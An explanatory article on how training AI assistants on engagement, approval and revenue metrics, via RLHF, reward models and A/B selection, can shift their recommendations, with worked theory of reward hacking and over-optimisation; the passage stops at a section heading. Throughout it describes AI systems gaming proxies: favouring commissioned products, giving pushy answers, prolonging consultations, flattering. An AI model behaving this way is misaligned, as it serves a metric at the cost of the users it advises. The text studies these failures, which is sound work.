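# How training on engagement, approval and revenue metrics changes what AI models say and recommend

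## How a business metric reaches a model

Companies that offer AI assistants measure how often people use them, how people rate their answers and how much revenue they bring in. Some companies also train their assistants on these metrics or use the metrics to choose which version to release. A business metric can then change what an assistant says and recommends without anyone writing instructions for that change.

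A company that makes a shopping assistant for headphones might track the share of shoppers who return within a week and the commission sellers pay when someone buys through the chat. Shoppers instead want to know which headphones suit them, whether the price is fair, and perhaps whether they need a new pair at all. Accurate, useful advice on these questions is the *intended goal*, which is what the designers or users want from the model. Return visits and commission are *proxy objectives*, measurable quantities that a company optimises in place of the intended goal.

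Companies use proxies because the quality of advice is hard to record. Nobody knows at the end of a chat whether the advice was good, and the shopper may not know for months. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the intended goal as $r^*(x,y)$, an unobservable score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the proxy as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$, the score used in training. Problems arise when the two scores rank responses differently. If a shopper's old headphones work fine, "keep them" may rank first by $r^*$, but it ranks last by commission because it earns nothing.

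Ranking answers by a business metric may often agree well enough with ranking them by the quality of their advice, because people who get good advice come back and buy more. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a warning against relying on that agreement. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

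### The training sequence

A language model contains billions of numbers called weights. Given some text, the weights determine the probability of every possible response, and training changes the weights to make some responses more likely and others less likely. A *policy* is a model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model produces fluent text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then adjust the model's weights so that it imitates good responses to prompts, written by humans or existing models. This method is limited by the need to produce those responses first. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write a better one.

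So developers collect comparisons. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

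If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%. The fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. It uses which response won each comparison, but not who chose it or why, so a company can replace the rater's verdict with a count of clicks without changing the mathematics.

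Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses likelier. When the scores come from people's judgements, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually subtract a cost, the *KL penalty*, for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\text{maximise the average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

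Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term is the average, over the responses the policy now produces, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response is than it was at the start. For a response whose probability has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, that logarithm is about 2.3. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of KL. The trade-off between score and penalty has an exact solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

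The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those raters compared. Without it, the policy can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. But the penalty limits only how far the policy moves, so a shift towards recommending more expensive headphones is penalised as much as an equally large shift towards better advice.

Deployed models are usually trained on several rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward signals for ChatGPT cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, so a business metric can affect that behaviour even when it is one signal among many.

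### Four routes from metric to weights

The most direct way to train a model on a business metric is to use the metric itself as the reward, without a separate reward model. Cursor, a company that makes an editor for programmers, trains Tab this way to suggest the next edit as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the scheme with a simplified reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so a policy that maximises the reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above one in four. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the reactions for the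 next training step. Cursor trains Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, in a similar way, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing new weights as often as every five hours.

The shopping assistant's maker could do the same with commission. Return visits are harder to optimise, probably mainly because they happen later and can't be tied to a particular response, whereas a programmer accepts a specific suggestion soon after seeing it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, warns that very long-term signals such as user retention can be much harder to model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trains the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives a different reason. It says direct optimisation of engagement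 metrics is impossible because they are non-differentiable (no formula links a small change in the weights to a change in the metric). That can't fully explain the difficulty, because a programmer's keypress is no more differentiable than a return visit, and Cursor's algorithm learns from keypresses by trial and error.

A business metric can reach a model indirectly, through a reward model that developers fit to *user signals*, which are recorded user reactions that can serve as training data. Han and colleagues used the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the researchers built a set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. They then trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart from the conversation and the reply, and added its score to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. The weights for helpfulness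 and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for the heart score was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

Clicks can also supply the preference data for training. Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text, and Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model behind it on past ads. They paired texts that an advertiser had run with the same image, title and target audience, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the pairs and ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a length penalty. Clicks from thousands of Facebook users, who did not know they were rating anything, thus replaced the judgments of paid raters.

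A company can also use the metric to select the conversations a model learns from, without changing the reward. Nie and colleagues generate several candidate replies to a real user's message, score them, and keep the best one if its score clears a threshold. They add the replies they keep to the supervised fine-tuning data, which the model learns to imitate. Two of the scores they use to rank the candidates are the predicted probabilities that the user will give a thumbs-up and that the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes.

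*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a commercial version of the same idea. Javo, an AI sales agent from the company where Tannenbaum works, was trained partly on 190,000 pairs of seller's turns, each pair taken from matched points in two conversations. The preferred turn came from a conversation in which the customer went on to state an intention to buy, make a booking or leave contact details, and the other came from one in which the customer stalled or left. The training method adjusts the model directly from these pairs, so nobody had to judge whether buying left the customer better off.

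The last route is the easiest to overlook because it involves no training signal. Before a launch, companies commonly run an *A/B test*, giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions and comparing what the groups do. Meta runs one for every model update or promising change to the training recipe, typically giving each version 10% of traffic and measuring for a week. Nie and colleagues mainly report changes in engagement breadth (roughly, the share of users who are active in an average period) and engagement depth (how much the active ones use the product). The team used these tests to choose training methods as well as which finished model to ship. It switched from one reinforcement learning algorithm to another after the second raised breadth by 1.52%.

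Selection of this kind changes behaviour even if the metric is not part of any reward. Suppose the shopping assistant's maker trains eight candidates purely for accuracy, then picks the one with the most return visits. The candidates will still differ by accident in other ways, such as how warmly they praise a shopper's taste. Suppose this warmth has a correlation of 0.5 with return visits across candidates. The highest of eight draws from a bell curve is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen candidate will on average be about 0.7 standard deviations warmer than the average candidate. These numbers are invented, and noise in the test would shrink the effect. The engineers never asked for warmth, and they would find nothing about it in the reward code.

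One round like this changes the model only slightly, but the changes can add up if the winning model influences the next generation. At Meta it does, because conversations with the deployed model supply training material for its successor. Nie and colleagues showed that style can carry over this way. They hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them, yet the policy's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trains on.

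Companies can apply the same filter before any user sees the model. Han and colleagues compared their heart predictor's scores with live results for ten versions of the chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95, which they considered high enough to use the score to block releases that would earn fewer hearts. They recommend combining the score with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. OpenAI runs small-scale tests that measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Such results contributed to its decision to launch a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

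### Why a system prompt is different

A much simpler way to make the assistant favour expensive headphones is to tell it to in the system prompt, which is text the company places before the user's conversation. The model receives this text as part of its input each time it responds. A system prompt might also set a tone, list current offers or name a sponsor. It doesn't change the model's weights, so an instruction stops having an effect once the company deletes it. A habit learned in training stays in the model whatever the prompt, and there is no single sentence that anyone could find and delete to remove it.

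When OpenAI decided that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong, it edited the system prompt late on Sunday night to soften the behaviour quickly. To remove the behaviour at its source, it had to restore the previous model, which it began doing on Monday and which took about 24 hours.

Researchers can separate the two influences by holding one of them constant. Tannenbaum gave Javo and a rival agent, which ran on a general-purpose model, the same system prompt template, tools and output filters on each website, so any difference in sales had to come from the weights. But that difference may not have come from Javo's commercial training, because the two agents' models were also built on different base models.

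A promise about system messages does not cover optimisation, and OpenAI has made separate commitments on the two. It says it will never use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to compromise objectivity on purpose. It also says it intends to optimise responses for user benefit, not revenue.

### Engagement, approval and revenue

How much harm any of these routes can do depends on the metric, and some metrics sit closer to the user's benefit than others.

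Approval metrics, such as thumbs-up rates and hearts, come closest to measuring whether an answer helped, because the person it was meant to help rates the answer itself. But that person rates it too early, as when a shopper approves a headphone recommendation before wearing the headphones. Measures of what happens later reduce this problem. For example, Cursor compares versions of Composer partly by whether the model's edits stay in the programmer's code.

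Engagement metrics, such as return visits, session length or daily active users, are a step further away, since they record what people do with the product but not why. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a shopper may equally come back because the first recommendation was wrong or because the assistant is pleasant company.

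Approval and engagement are also hard to separate when a company trains on an approval signal partly because it predicts engagement. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, defined as still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day of use. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They treat this as evidence that hearts reflect long-term satisfaction, which assumes that users who return are satisfied.

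Revenue metrics are usually the furthest from the shopper's interest, because they measure what the company gains. The shopper's interest counts only to the extent that it affects the sale. If one seller pays 12% commission and another pays 4%, moving shoppers from the second to the first triples the company's income on equally priced headphones without benefiting the buyers. Ad clicks are even further removed. Jiang and colleagues describe click-through rate as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady training signal.

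A company can bring a revenue metric closer to users' interests by excluding sales that are later refunded or cancelled. Tannenbaum's main measure of success on sites that take payments does this for up to 30 days after the trial. In the pairs used to train Javo, a turn counted as the better one if the customer moved towards buying, even if the customer later cancelled or got a refund.

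## What theory says about optimising a proxy

How far a metric pulls a model away from its users' interests depends on how hard the company optimises it, as well as on which metric the company picks. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a formula gives the size of the pull exactly. The best possible policy, which no further training on the same objective could improve, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

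$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponential factor is $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ does the rescaling.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. Moving a little probability onto a response adds, per unit moved, $r$ to the expected reward and $\beta(\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + 1)$ to the penalty. At the optimum, reward minus added penalty must be the same for every response, because otherwise the policy could improve by moving probability from a response where it is lower to one where it is higher. So $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$.

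Suppose a shopping assistant can answer a question about headphones by recommending either of two equally good pairs, and before training it recommends each half the time. The rewards are identical except that the first pair earns a commission, which adds 0.1. With penalty weight $\beta = 0.1$, the commission multiplies the odds of recommending the first pair by $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, so after training the assistant recommends it 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ and the share is 88%. With no penalty, the share would be 100%, however small the commission.

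Training has changed how often the assistant gives each answer, but not the wording of either. Neither answer mentions commission, so a shopper who sees one of them can't tell that anything has changed. The assistant has acquired a *learned commercial preference*, a tendency to favour some products or behaviours that training on a commercial metric has put into the weights. This shift has little effect on the KL penalty. Moving from 50% to 73% adds about 0.11 to the KL term, and recommending the first pair every time would add only 0.69. A developer who watches total KL, which also includes every change in tone and length, would probably not notice either increase.

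*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as evidence. On this reading, a commission counts in exactly the same way as evidence that one pair suits the shopper better. A commission can also offset lower helpfulness, because rewards that add in the exponent become factors that multiply. If the first pair scored 0.05 lower on the helpfulness reward but still earned the extra 0.1, its total reward would be 0.05 higher. At $\beta = 0.05$, the model would again recommend it 73% of the time, even though it is the worse product.

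In practice, training doesn't fully reach this optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compared three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) with the exact solution on a summarisation task and a safety task. All three achieved substantially less reward than the optimum at the same KL. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the optimum, though at the high end it needed almost 10,000 responses per question. Meta's selection among candidate replies is a similar method on a smaller scale.

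A trained policy can also end up more lopsided than the formula implies. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network can easily learn to produce one response almost every time but may be unable to produce the exact mixture, so a small $\beta$ can drive it towards ever fewer responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards fewer responses to reward maximisation itself, which the KL penalty only opposes. In the headphone example, an assistant that should split its recommendations 88 to 12 might recommend the same pair to nearly everyone.

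### When users gain and when they lose

If the two pairs of headphones really are equally good and cost the same, the shopper loses nothing from the commission. To find out when shoppers do lose, one has to bring in the intended goal, $r^*$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that optimal training on a reward $r$ changes the average of $r^*$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r^*,\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

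The fraction is the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. The covariance is calculated over the starting model's responses, and it is positive when the responses that training makes more likely tend to be the better ones. The result assumes that training reaches the optimum, but it holds whatever the distribution of rewards.

When $\beta$ is large, the fraction is close to $1 + (r - \text{average } r)/\beta$, so the change is roughly the ordinary covariance of $r^*$ and $r$, divided by $\beta$. Any proxy that correlates positively with the intended goal on the model's usual answers will therefore help at first. When $\beta$ is small, the highest-scoring responses mostly determine the change, even if the starting model almost never gives them.

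An invented example shows how the sign can flip. Half of an assistant's answers are useless, with a business score of 0 and a value to the shopper of 0. Another 49% are good, with a score of 1 and a value of 1. The last 1% are pushy: they sell very well, with a score of 2, but leave the shopper worse off, with a value of −1. Score and value have a correlation of 0.83 across these answers, which most product teams would be very happy with. The formula for the optimum then gives:

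| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of pushy answers | Average business score | Average value to shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 52% | 1.51 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Training helps shoppers at first because it mostly replaces useless answers with good ones, but later it starts replacing good answers with pushy ones. Researchers call training past this turning point *over-optimisation*, and they have measured the same pattern of improvement followed by decline with real reward models.

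Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on $r^*$ itself. The gap between them depends on the proxy's error through $\exp(\text{error}/\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ squares that factor, just as it turned 2.7 into 7.4 in the commission example. They also show that when the proxy's errors are small on the starting model's answers, the loss is at most a constant times the typical size of the error. How reassuring this is depends heavily on $\beta$. In the worst case, for scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the constant is almost five billion.

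Some developers average several reward models in the hope that their errors cancel. The same paper proves that this works for errors that differ from model to model, with the remaining error shrinking roughly as one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging does not reduce errors that the models share. If every model learns from the same users' heart reactions, and those users like flattery, the averaged reward will favour flattery too. A commission written into the reward is the extreme case, since every reward model would include it.

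In principle, a company could use the covariance formula before training. It would sample answers from the current model, get a business score and an expert score for each, and calculate how training on the business score would change the expert score. In the paper's tests of a related estimate, about a thousand answers per question were usually enough, but more were needed when $\beta$ was small, which is also when rare answers matter most. A thousand samples would contain about ten of the pushy answers in the example, but probably none of a type that the model gives once in 10,000 answers. The expert scores would also have to be a decent measure of good advice, which the company didn't have to begin with.

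### Selecting on a noisy score

Measurement error alone can make a proxy mislead, even when nobody has a stake in the answer, and how badly it misleads depends on the kind of error. In a simple model, the proxy score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the response's real quality and $X$ is error. If the two are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, because quality and error vary equally and so each accounts for half of the score on average. If the error had three times the variance of quality, the same score would correspond to an expected quality of 1.

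Actual quality is lower than the score of 4 suggests, but a higher score still means higher quality. This can stop being true when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding a given value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows. Extreme errors are then rare but not negligible.

As a rough illustration, suppose quality follows the same bell curve and the proxy measures it perfectly, except that one response in a thousand gets 10 extra points by mistake. If a company keeps only responses that score above 2, their average quality is 2.3, because good responses far outnumber mistakes. If it raises the bar to 4, the average drops to 0.13, because only about three responses in 100,000 have a quality above 4 and the mistakes outnumber them by around thirty to one. In this example, average quality would rise again once the bar was well above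 10, because even a response with 10 undeserved points would have to be good to clear it. A true heavy tail contains mistakes of every size, so no bar is high enough to bring average quality back up.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved both halves of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assuming that quality and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the expected quality of responses above the bar falls back to the average of all responses as the bar rises. But if the error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

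A KL penalty doesn't prevent the bad case, because a policy can earn a huge average reward by very occasionally giving an extremely high-scoring response. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is initially $1/t^2$ for large $t$. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average reward and only about 0.006 to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million also adds at least 1 to the average reward, but only about 0.00001 to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues showed that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence. If quality itself is light-tailed, such a policy gives users practically nothing extra, since quality can rise only slightly when the policy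 hardly changes.

The paper tested whether real rewards are heavy-tailed by running two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, including random strings and replies from a chat model. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, although one set was ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found a best one so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The paper takes this as evidence of light tails, but acknowledges that nobody can search all possible strings.

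Clicks, accepted edits and predicted chances of a heart all have upper limits, so they can't cause this failure. Cursor's simplified reward, for example, never goes above 0.75. Revenue in dollars could cause it if a few enormous orders account for much of the total. A company could cap the reward per order, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can create a new mismatch when the large values are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

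Independence is the weakest assumption here, and the paper acknowledges that reality seems to violate it. Even a simple violation can break the result. In the paper's example, quality follows a bell curve, and the proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones, with quality between −1 and 1. The proxy is correct on average at every level of quality, and its error is light-tailed. Yet as the minimum score rises, the responses that meet it are nearly all middling ones whose scores are too high by chance. The paper gives their expected quality in the limit as 0, but working it through gives 1, the top of the middling range. In either case, quality stops improving while the score keeps going up. A shop that ranks products by reviews would have this problem if mediocre products had the most erratic reviews.

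Kwa and colleagues conclude only that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. They don't think the catastrophic version is the most likely outcome of ordinary training, because the policies that produce it are only one family among many with high reward.

### What the metric leaves out

A proxy can also do damage through what it omits, even if it measures everything it covers perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the example requires the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement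 quality with some effort, so they optimise the sum of those two.

Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality, and 7 each for diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 100 and the total utility is 16. The proxy, which counts only revenue and engagement quality, is 2. As the system increases those two at the expense of the others, total utility rises at first, reaching its highest possible value of 20 when all four are at 5. The proxy is then 10, but it can keep rising until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. At that point the proxy and total utility are both 14.1, so total utility is lower than at the start.

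The general theorem assumes that more of every attribute is better, that attributes compete for something limited, and that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce the last condition, because the tenth improvement in ad revenue is worth less than the first and requires giving up more of everything else. Under these assumptions, if a fixed proxy omits even one attribute, and that attribute can fall far enough, a system that fully optimises the proxy will eventually push total utility below any given level. This is true whichever attributes are missing.

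For a shopping assistant, the scarce resource could be the length of a reply, where a sentence about a matching case replaces one about the returns policy. Wang and colleagues describe the same weakness as compression, in which developers reduce many qualities to one score. Very different answers can then get the same score, and optimisation favours the ones that are easiest to produce.

It is unclear how soon this would hurt a real assistant, because the theorem is about where optimisation ends up. A mediocre assistant may have plenty of room to improve on every attribute before improving one means worsening another. The theorem also assumes that a proxy includes some attributes and ignores all the others. Return visits don't fit that assumption well, because a shopper who regrets a purchase may stay away even if the metric doesn't explicitly include regret. Such a metric leaves out whatever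 shoppers don't notice or don't act on.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The system could leave the attributes missing from the proxy unchanged, which is hard to arrange when nobody has listed them. Or people could keep revising the proxy. In their proof for the second remedy, designers pick the attributes that matter most at the moment, optimise those by a small amount, and then choose again. The proof requires that the system doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to respond. Cursor's rapid updates to Composer therefore help correct mistakes if engineers also revisit the reward, but otherwise only speed up the optimisation.

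### A means rewarded as an end

Return visits would have another weakness even if they reflected everything shoppers care about. A visit is valuable to a shopper mainly because it may lead to the right headphones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a reward gives credit for this kind of intermediate step.

The example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0. From there the agent can occasionally move to an intermediate state, where the reward is -1 per step. The next move takes it to the goal, which gives a large reward, and then it returns to the common state for a long wait. In the headphone case, the common state is a shopper who needs nothing, the intermediate state is a consultation that takes up the shopper's time, and the goal is a good purchase, after which the shopper needs nothing for years.

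Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20, each step in the intermediate state gives −1, and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step. The best policy always moves on from the intermediate state, and its average reward is 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives 1 instead of −1 for each step in the intermediate state, because consultations lead to good purchases. Under the proxy, always moving on averages 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state averages 1. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore keeps the consultation going forever, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

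The paper proves that even a slight confusion between the reward of a state and its value as a step towards later rewards has this effect, if the reward at the goal is large enough and the wait is long enough. It also proves that standard reward learning can produce this confusion by itself. When people compare two outcomes, they think about what each will lead to. A reward model trained on the assumption that they judge only the outcomes themselves will, given enough comparisons of single steps, learn each state's value in place of its reward.

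A 2018 video game experiment provides some evidence of this. An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of going on to fetch a key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which is treated by having the patient resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the AI is rewarded for each short success, curing the patient ends the reward, so the policy that earns the most reward may be to repeat the easy exercises forever.

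Training on retention makes the confusion deliberate, and the paper's two conditions help to show where this would do the most harm. The real benefit has to be something that can't come often, and the intermediate step has to be easy to repeat with little benefit to the user. Buying headphones and therapy both fit, and perhaps dating does too. Programming fits much less well, because a programmer will have another problem tomorrow, so the assistant doesn't lose a visit by fixing today's bug.

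The proof covers only the three-state example, and the authors say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. Real customers can also leave, which limits stalling in a way the model does not include. An assistant that never reaches a recommendation will lose shoppers to one that does. A policy rewarded after each reply also has no direct incentive to withhold a solution until a later visit. That incentive appears when training covers many visits, or when the company chooses between finished models by how many users come back.

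### Whether any incomplete proxy is safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise condition for a proxy that can't fail. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that fails the intended goal. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

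A proxy can ignore some differences in value and still be safe, at least for an assistant that always recommends a single product. Suppose three pairs of headphones are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a shopper, and the proxy scores them 3, 1 and 1. Although the proxy gives the second and third pairs the same score, it never ranks a worse pair above a better one.

The proxy is no longer safe, though, when a language model assigns probabilities to its answers. An assistant that always recommends the second pair has a true value of 2 and a proxy score of 1. Another assistant that recommends the best pair 10% of the time and the worst pair 90% of the time has a true value of 1.2 and a proxy score of 1.2. Training on the proxy would favour the second assistant, which is much worse for shoppers.

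Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of possible policies includes all small variations around at least one policy, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Expected reward is a weighted average, so policies with equal scores lie on flat, parallel sheets in the space of possible behaviour. Unless the proxy's sheets line up with those of the true reward, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the slopes of the two rewards. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also includes all small variations around at least one policy.

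When a company chooses from a finite set of policies, there is some safe proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant, provided the policies' behaviour doesn't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds that condition, which the original theorem had missed. If eight candidate assistants differed only in how often they recommend one pair of headphones over another, any proxy that distinguished them would put them in either the right order or exactly the reverse. If the candidates meet the condition, choosing between them in an A/B test allows safe proxies in a way that reinforcement learning doesn't. But the theorem doesn't show how to find a safe proxy, and it gives no reason to think that return visits would be one.

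This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny and training would never come near either policy. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls its own definition "arguably too strict" and notes that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee for an imperfect metric, but a company can't use it to predict whether next month's update will be worse for users than this month's.

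### What a well-correlated proxy can still do

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that designers choose a proxy because it goes along with the intended goal in ordinary behaviour. It therefore requires only that the proxy have a positive correlation, written here as $\rho$, with the true reward under the starting policy. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy did. A policy that benefits users only slightly more than the starting policy therefore does not count as reward hacking.

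Their main theorem gives a minimum for the change in true reward:

$$\frac{\Delta r^*}{\sigma^*} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde r}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\Delta$ terms are the changes in average true and proxy reward, and the $\sigma$ terms are their standard deviations under the starting policy. The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) term measures how far the new policy has moved. It resembles KL, but it grows much faster when the policy makes a rare response common. If the gain on the proxy exceeds the square-root term, users are certain to benefit. The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the further the policy can safely move.

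The invented assistant with the pushy answers illustrates the theorem. With $\beta = 1$, the theorem guarantees that the average value to shoppers rises by at least 0.14, and the actual rise is 0.18. With $\beta = 0.5$, the guaranteed minimum is 0.16, and the actual rise is again 0.18. With $\beta = 0.25$, the theorem no longer guarantees a rise and allows a fall of up to 0.57. The actual fall is 0.53. From $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 0.25$, the KL grows about fifteenfold, while $\chi^2$ grows more than ninetyfold because pushy answers increase from 4% to 52%. The paper therefore recommends penalising $\chi^2$ instead of KL.

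They tested the idea in five settings, four of them simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a robot watering tomatoes. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the real goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. With a suitable penalty, training on the same proxy made journeys shorter than before training.

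The fifth setting was RLHF for a language model, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model had a true reward of 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.9. Training on an imperfect proxy therefore helped when the policy stayed near its starting point, but the gain was small compared with the loss from training without a penalty.

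In the insulin and pandemic simulations, penalties that compared only the actions taken at each moment failed to improve on the starting policy. Small changes in each dose added up to very different glucose levels. Penalties based on the situations the policy ended up in worked better. The two kinds of penalty are the same for single chatbot replies but differ over long conversations, so a sales agent that nudges a customer slightly at every turn may be closer to the insulin case.

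These results are encouraging for a company whose metric tracks good advice, and Laidlaw and colleagues are right that a proxy doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. But their guarantee requires an estimate of the correlation, so someone has to measure the intended goal on at least a sample of ordinary answers. The reported results also use the penalty strength that worked best on the true reward, which a company that sees only its business score can't identify. In the table above, such a company would see the score rise from 0.51 to 2.00 without any sign of where shoppers began to lose.

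## Measurements of reward models pushed too far

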